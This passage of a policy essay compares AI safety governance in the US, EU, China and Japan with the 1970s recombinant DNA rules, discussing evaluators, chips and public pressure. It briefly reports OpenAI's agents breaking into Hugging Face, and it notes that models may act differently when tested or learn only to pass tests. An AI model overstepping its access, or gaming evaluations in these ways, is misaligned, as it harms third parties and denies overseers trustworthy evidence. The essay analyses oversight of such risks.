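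The Act left the details of how a company could meet these duties to a code of practice. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and Bengio led the group on technical measures for reducing systemic risk. About a thousand companies, researchers, campaign groups and others could comment on successive drafts. The European Commission published the final version in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

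This is the largest formal role scientists have had in writing AI rules in any of the four jurisdictions. They drafted the text that companies would follow, whereas the California group only advised on a principle. The arrangement still falls well short of the 1976 one. The code is voluntary, although a company that rejects it has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act in another way. The Commission approved the final text, and companies that sign write their own risk thresholds within the code's requirements.

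The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the product. It did not propose the same delay for general-purpose models.

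The Commission's AI Office can demand information, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to a dangerous model, but officials decide how to respond. German biologists on the ZKBS were in a similar position after 1990.

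The European outcome is resistance rather than replacement, because legislators held the authority to decide from the start and European AI researchers had never governed themselves except through voluntary principles.

### China regulates services and asks experts for frameworks

China also has binding rules on AI, but they apply to public services, while the NIH rules apply to research. The interim measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other government bodies issued in 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with officials. Its models must not produce content that, for example, undermines state power. The measures exempt research and internal use as long as the public cannot use the service.

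China's measures are strict about the content chatbots may show the public, which is a political concern more than a scientific one. A Chinese developer can train a dangerous model without triggering them, although other laws may apply. NIH did the opposite, controlling laboratory experiments and leaving commercial companies largely alone.

China's ethics review reaches further into research. The general review measures of 2023, which followed the He Jiankui scandal, also cover AI. Some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health, need a second review by outside experts. This second review resembles the old biohazard committees more than anything in the American accord does, but ministries decide which projects need it and officials organise it.

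China has relied on voluntary documents for the most capable models. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance with close ties to the government. Like the companies in Seoul, they promised to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers. A national standards committee published an AI safety governance framework in September 2024. A second version, published a year later, discusses people losing control of AI. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, proposed a framework with red lines for dangerous capabilities and lower "yellow lines" as early warnings.

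The Shanghai framework has much in common with Western company frameworks and with the Beijing red lines of 2024, so Chinese and foreign researchers share ideas about what to test for. But the Chinese state has not made the framework's thresholds compulsory. As with gene editing, the wording has transferred more easily than the authority to apply it. China's outcome is resistance. As with the Soviet rules of 1978, experts borrow technical language from abroad, and officials decide when it becomes binding.

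### Japan passes a law and keeps its guidelines

Japanese scientists again moved early. In February 2017, a month after the Asilomar meeting, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence adopted ethical guidelines for its members. They cover honesty, safety and respect for privacy. Under the last one, an AI system should itself follow the guidelines if it is to become a member of society. The organization could not withhold research money or stop a company's work.

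Ministries then took over, as they had with recombinant DNA. In April 2024 Japan's trade and communications ministries combined several earlier documents into the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business. Japan had also used its 2023 G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima process, which produced an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Japanese ministries thus helped write the international model for AI, whereas in biotechnology they may have followed the OECD's.

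In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed an Act to promote the research, development and use of AI, which took full effect that September. The Act created a headquarters of ministers under the prime minister to prepare a national plan. It also requires companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the company concerned, but the Act does not impose fines or require licences.

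A company might still take the Japanese ministries' advice seriously, because those ministries also award contracts and regulate its other business. Administrative guidance worked this way in biotechnology. It is less certain to work on an American developer that sells its models in Japan over the internet and needs few Japanese permits.

The Act does not fit neatly into any of the three outcomes. Japan now has a statute, but it supports the guidelines, whereas the 2003 law on modified organisms backed the rules with penalties. The best description is resistance, led by officials with advice from researchers and companies. Japan has preserved more of the 1970s approach than the others, in that its rules are flexible and ministries can change them quickly. But that power belongs to civil servants, and the AI society's guidelines remain a code for its own members.

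## Whether AI meets the conditions for transfer

The United States, the European Union, China and Japan have all consulted AI researchers, but none has left the safety of the most capable models to independent scientists. The genetic engineering cases suggest why, though they also changed the three conditions. Public trust mattered less than officials' willingness to rely on scientists. Companies' money led to a statute mainly where guidelines were no longer enough to get the companies permission to operate. Protest mattered where objectors could reach an institution that could stop the work.

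### Liking AI and trusting scientists

Most international polls about AI measure how people feel about it. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, finds that excitement and nervousness are now almost equal worldwide and that the same people often feel both. People in Asia and Latin America are more excited, while those in Europe and North America are more nervous.

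Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) mostly measures trust in products and companies. Net trust, the share of people who trust minus the share who do not, averages about 50 points in Africa, South America and Asia. Distrust is almost entirely confined to rich, English-speaking countries, and Americans trust the AI industry less than nearly any other industry Morning Consult tracks. In Japan, trust in ChatGPT and Gemini has risen along with their use. But people's trust in a chatbot does not show who they think should write the rules for training future ones.

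People report fairly high trust in scientists when surveys ask about them directly. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed about 72,000 people and found average trust of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of 47 countries, found that people had more confidence in universities and research institutions to develop and use AI than in governments or commercial companies.

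It is unclear how far this confidence extends to the people who would govern AI. The biologists who wrote safety rules in the 1970s mostly worked at universities and research institutes, but many of the researchers best able to judge a frontier model work for the company that built it. A survey respondent who trusts scientists might still distrust these researchers because of their employer.

The 1976 arrangement also needed a government official to put scientists' advice into force. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most likely to trust their governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. It reports that 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54 per cent and 81 per cent in Singapore. Distrust of government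 might make Americans readier to accept scientists as an alternative, but it could also weaken any agency that tried to enforce the scientists' recommendations.

Officials' own confidence is easier to judge from their actions. The European Commission let independent experts lead the drafting of its code for AI developers, whereas the White House turned to companies and security agencies. In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

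### The money at stake

In 1975 most experts on recombinant DNA held university posts and relied on public grants. By contrast, companies built almost 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 per cent a year earlier, according to the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index. The 2024 edition shows that new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada divided about equally between industry and universities in 2011, but by 2022 about 71 per cent went to industry and 20 per cent to universities.

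Genentech raised about $35 million in its initial public offering in October 1980, five years after Asilomar. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its offering on 19 November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Adjusted for inflation, Anthropic raised several hundred times as much as Genentech.

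Sums like these make it harder to find disinterested experts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating or depend on it financially. Employees who own shares would fail this test, including the safety researchers who know the models best.

Public bodies have similar difficulties. Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, a British agency that funds advanced research, took a lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep his ARIA post. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". West Germany had a comparable case in 1978, when Hofschneider helped found Biogen and joined the ZKBS, but far fewer experts had such opportunities then.

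On the question of a statute, American AI companies fall between Hoechst, which came to want one, and the drug companies that defended the NIH Guidelines. The AI companies can still train and release most models under standards they wrote themselves, but federal officials held up models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. If officials can stop a company without a published standard, the company has good reason to want one. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois law that requires annual audits.

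China has several large developers with a lot to lose. Europe and Japan have fewer, so many of their companies are mainly interested in AI as customers. Customers can lobby too, as they did in July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, signed an open letter asking the European Union to delay parts of its AI Act for two years.

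### Data centre votes and other public pressure

AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 per cent of American adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 per cent thought development was too slow. These opinions affect scientists' authority only if people can act on them.

Opponents targeted data centres, the buildings that house AI companies' chips. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

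Cambridge's mayor similarly used the city's health powers against Harvard's laboratory in 1976. But the Cambridge ordinance set conditions for the experiments, whereas a town that rejects a data centre has no influence over how a company tests its models. The company can also build elsewhere, as the Genetics Institute did after leaving Somerville. The votes are therefore strong evidence of organised opposition to AI's physical expansion and weaker evidence of pressure on safety rules. They might still encourage politicians who want to regulate the models.

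European opponents have also stopped a data centre. In 2022 Meta gave up plans for a very large one in Zeewolde, in the Netherlands, after a local party that opposed it won the municipal elections. Other campaigns target the law more directly. In November 2025 more than 100 campaign groups and trade unions signed a statement against weakening the European Union's digital rules. The Commission still proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, so companies seem to have had more influence on that decision than the campaigners did.

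The Chinese state does not allow independent movements to organise against its policies, but public anger can reach officials in other ways. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* caused an outcry online with a long article about delivery riders who broke traffic laws to meet deadlines set by an algorithm. In July 2021 regulators told delivery platforms not to judge riders by the strictest standard their algorithms could produce. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 included protections for workers.

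Chinese citizens can sometimes use the courts as well. A law professor in Hangzhou sued a wildlife park for requiring visitors to scan their faces, and in November 2020 a judge ordered the park to delete his facial data. The country's highest court issued rules on facial recognition the following summer.

In both cases people objected to a company, and officials could respond without giving up any authority. Criticism of the state's own AI plans would be much riskier. Public pressure in China can therefore produce new rules, but it would probably not force the state to share decisions with citizens or independent scientists.

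Japan has had little organised protest about AI safety. Its most visible pressure group on AI represents publishers and studios. In October 2025, the group asked OpenAI to stop training its video model on their work without permission.

The table scores the four jurisdictions on the original conditions, with question marks where the evidence is thin:

| Jurisdiction | Trust in scientists | Industry stakes | Mass politics |
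|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mixed?: little trust in the AI industry or in government | High: home of most leading developers | High?: effective against data centres, less so on model safety |
| European Union | Mixed?: officials let experts lead the drafting of a code | Medium: few frontier developers, many business customers | Medium: unions, campaign groups and local protest |
| China | Unknown: polls mostly measure enthusiasm for AI | High: several large developers | Low?: anger at companies can reach officials |
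| Japan | Unknown: rising trust in AI products | Medium?: few frontier developers | Low |

Japan comes closest to meeting the conditions and has kept the most flexible rules. It is another case where weak protest coincides with the use of guidelines, although Japan's ministries preferred guidelines long before AI.

### Chips as a substitute for grants

NIH could enforce its rules because biologists needed its money. Frontier AI developers do not need public grants, but they do need enormous numbers of specialised chips, housed in large data centres that are much harder to hide than a flask of bacteria. A government could refuse chips or data-centre space to a company that broke safety rules.

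Unequal access to chips already leaves countries with very different computing capacity. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and the Netherlands and Japan make some of the equipment that chip factories need, so more than one government has some control over the supply.

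However, none of these governments has made access to chips conditional on following rules written by scientists, as NIH did with its grants. American officials restrict chips mainly to keep military and technological advantages over China. A Chinese developer cannot regain access by showing that its models are safe.

Withholding chips is also a slower sanction than withholding grants, because an AI company keeps the chips it has bought, while a biologist needed her grant renewed. Countries that lose access can make their own chips, although this takes years. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek already uses Huawei chips to run one of its models for customers.

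Investors might provide another sanction. Banks and landlords in Cambridge asked biotechnology companies for proof of the city's approval, and investors could similarly ask an AI company for a favourable report from outside experts. Companies would have some reason to comply while they are raising tens of billions of dollars. But investors also profit when a company releases a model quickly, so they may not want an evaluator who often finds problems.

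### Scoring companies on their promises

Any sanction depends on somebody finding out whether a company has complied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) tried to do this from public information, scoring sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments that companies had made to President Biden. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The six highest-scoring companies, each with at least 60 per cent, were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

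These scores measure disclosure as much as behaviour. A company could protect its weights well and still score zero because it had published nothing about its security. The commitments were also vague, so the researchers often had to decide what a company had promised before judging whether it had kept the promise. They partly blamed the White House, which had set up no way to monitor the commitments or inform the public about them. NIH, by contrast, had required a signed agreement for each grant.

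A high score did not mean that a company's systems were under control. Less than a year after the study ranked OpenAI first, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The rubric was not designed to predict such accidents, but anyone using it to measure safety would have been misled.

Companies also report on themselves. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said that the American and British AI safety institutes and several private evaluators had tested its o3 model before release, and had received early versions as well as the final candidates. This is more credible than a general promise because the named evaluators could contradict it if it were false. But a company that volunteers for testing can also stop. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute.

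### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why. Evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but the Hugging Face break-in originated much earlier in development. A model can also cause harm while only employees are using it, and outsiders cannot see whether the company's monitoring covers all of that use. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the break-in supports its case.

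Anthropic gave this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require them to remove information in predefined sensitive categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

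These terms were better than those for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). For that review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and the company could have blocked publication, though it did not remove anything.

OpenAI chose four evaluators: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for access, interviews, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail, which allows a comparison with METR's terms at Anthropic:

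| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like the company's own risk teams | Agreed material on training, testing and internal use | A few models, selected safety tests and records of earlier runs |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can remove information in set categories | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed | The same, and no results on models used only inside the company |

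Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also say publicly what access it asked for and did not get. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's staff wrote that their access is not comparable to an employee's.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes one critic, Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that only two of the evaluators seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantial. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its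 relationships with the evaluators.

Even an approved conversation may not lead to a published finding. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz reproduces Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz also notes that Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire look more like a contractor. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is common in computer security, but it means the public learns about problems late.

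### A report that outsiders cannot check

METR's first results show that outside evaluators can bring to light disagreements about whether a company is following its own rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The public would probably not have heard about this disagreement without outside evaluators.

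The review was part of a wider study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It also concluded, with great uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster.

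A British parliamentary committee asked for the full version of METR's report. In two letters dated 4 December, both titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf and Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, asked again. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne offered to keep the report confidential and set a deadline of 11 December. GMAG had handled companies' secrets in a similar way, but from 1978 the law required companies to notify it, whereas Anthropic's participation has been voluntary.

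Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners report to a regulator that can penalise the bank, whereas METR can only publish its opinion. METR has its own funding. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its share offering. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

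### No weakened bacterium for AI

Biologists in the 1970s could weaken a strain of *E. coli* and test how well it survived, but AI researchers have nothing comparable for the danger that a system will escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that the science of this risk is "nascent" and has no settled methods of measurement. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks the science does not yet support talk of auditing and verifying safety, because companies seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to check.

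Two evaluators can also reach different results for practical reasons. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October 2026 that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, and better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A test of the model alone might therefore miss what the agent can do.

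A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which a bacterium cannot do. Evidence about AI loses value quickly because companies replace their models every few months, whereas biologists in 1980 were still using the K-12 strain that had reassured them in 1977. This may be the most important technical difference from recombinant DNA, because experts could justify relaxing the NIH Guidelines by pointing to what they had learned.

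### How AI could still follow the model

The American arrangement of 1976 did not fully meet the three conditions either, yet the NIH Guidelines have lasted fifty years alongside a large biotechnology industry. High stakes and public unease therefore do not automatically rule out a large role for scientists.

Britain's version would suit AI better than the American one, because inspectors could use GMAG's advice to enforce a general safety law. Similarly, a panel of independent AI scientists could set the standard for testing a model, embedded evaluators could check the company against it, and a regulator could enforce it. The European Union already has a scientific panel and an office that can impose fines. California can already penalise companies that break their own safety frameworks, so its legislators would mainly need to replace the companies' thresholds with an independent one.

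The public might support this, since people have more confidence in universities than in companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outsiders into their offices before any law required it. The companies' terms are restrictive, but Anthropic loosened its terms within a few months, and evaluators can now tell the public what they were not allowed to see.

### Why the whole arrangement is unlikely to transfer

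Such a panel would advise under a statute, much as the ZKBS did after 1990. Fully scientist-led governance would require researchers to judge compliance without a statute, and this is where AI differs most from recombinant DNA. The scientists who understand frontier models best work for companies with trillions of dollars at stake. Independent evaluators depend on those companies for access, and nobody can withhold chips or money from a company because an evaluator is dissatisfied.

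The United States also has an unfavourable combination of conditions. Denmark and West Germany both had high industry stakes and strong protest before they passed their laws. American AI companies have much more at stake than Hoechst did, and opponents have started winning local votes. If model safety becomes a voting issue too, politicians will find it hard to leave decisions to industry experts, and companies may prefer a national law to dozens of local disputes.

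Weak protest in China and Japan does not make the full arrangement much more likely there. Chinese officials still decide which expert standards become binding, and Japanese ministries keep similar control through guidelines. Scientists in either country could gain more influence only if officials chose to give it to them.

The case against transfer is much stronger for the American model as a whole than for the British version, mainly because AI has neither a neutral funder nor a reliable form of containment. The British version required a law, an independent committee and inspectors, but it did not depend on companies being poor or the public staying silent.
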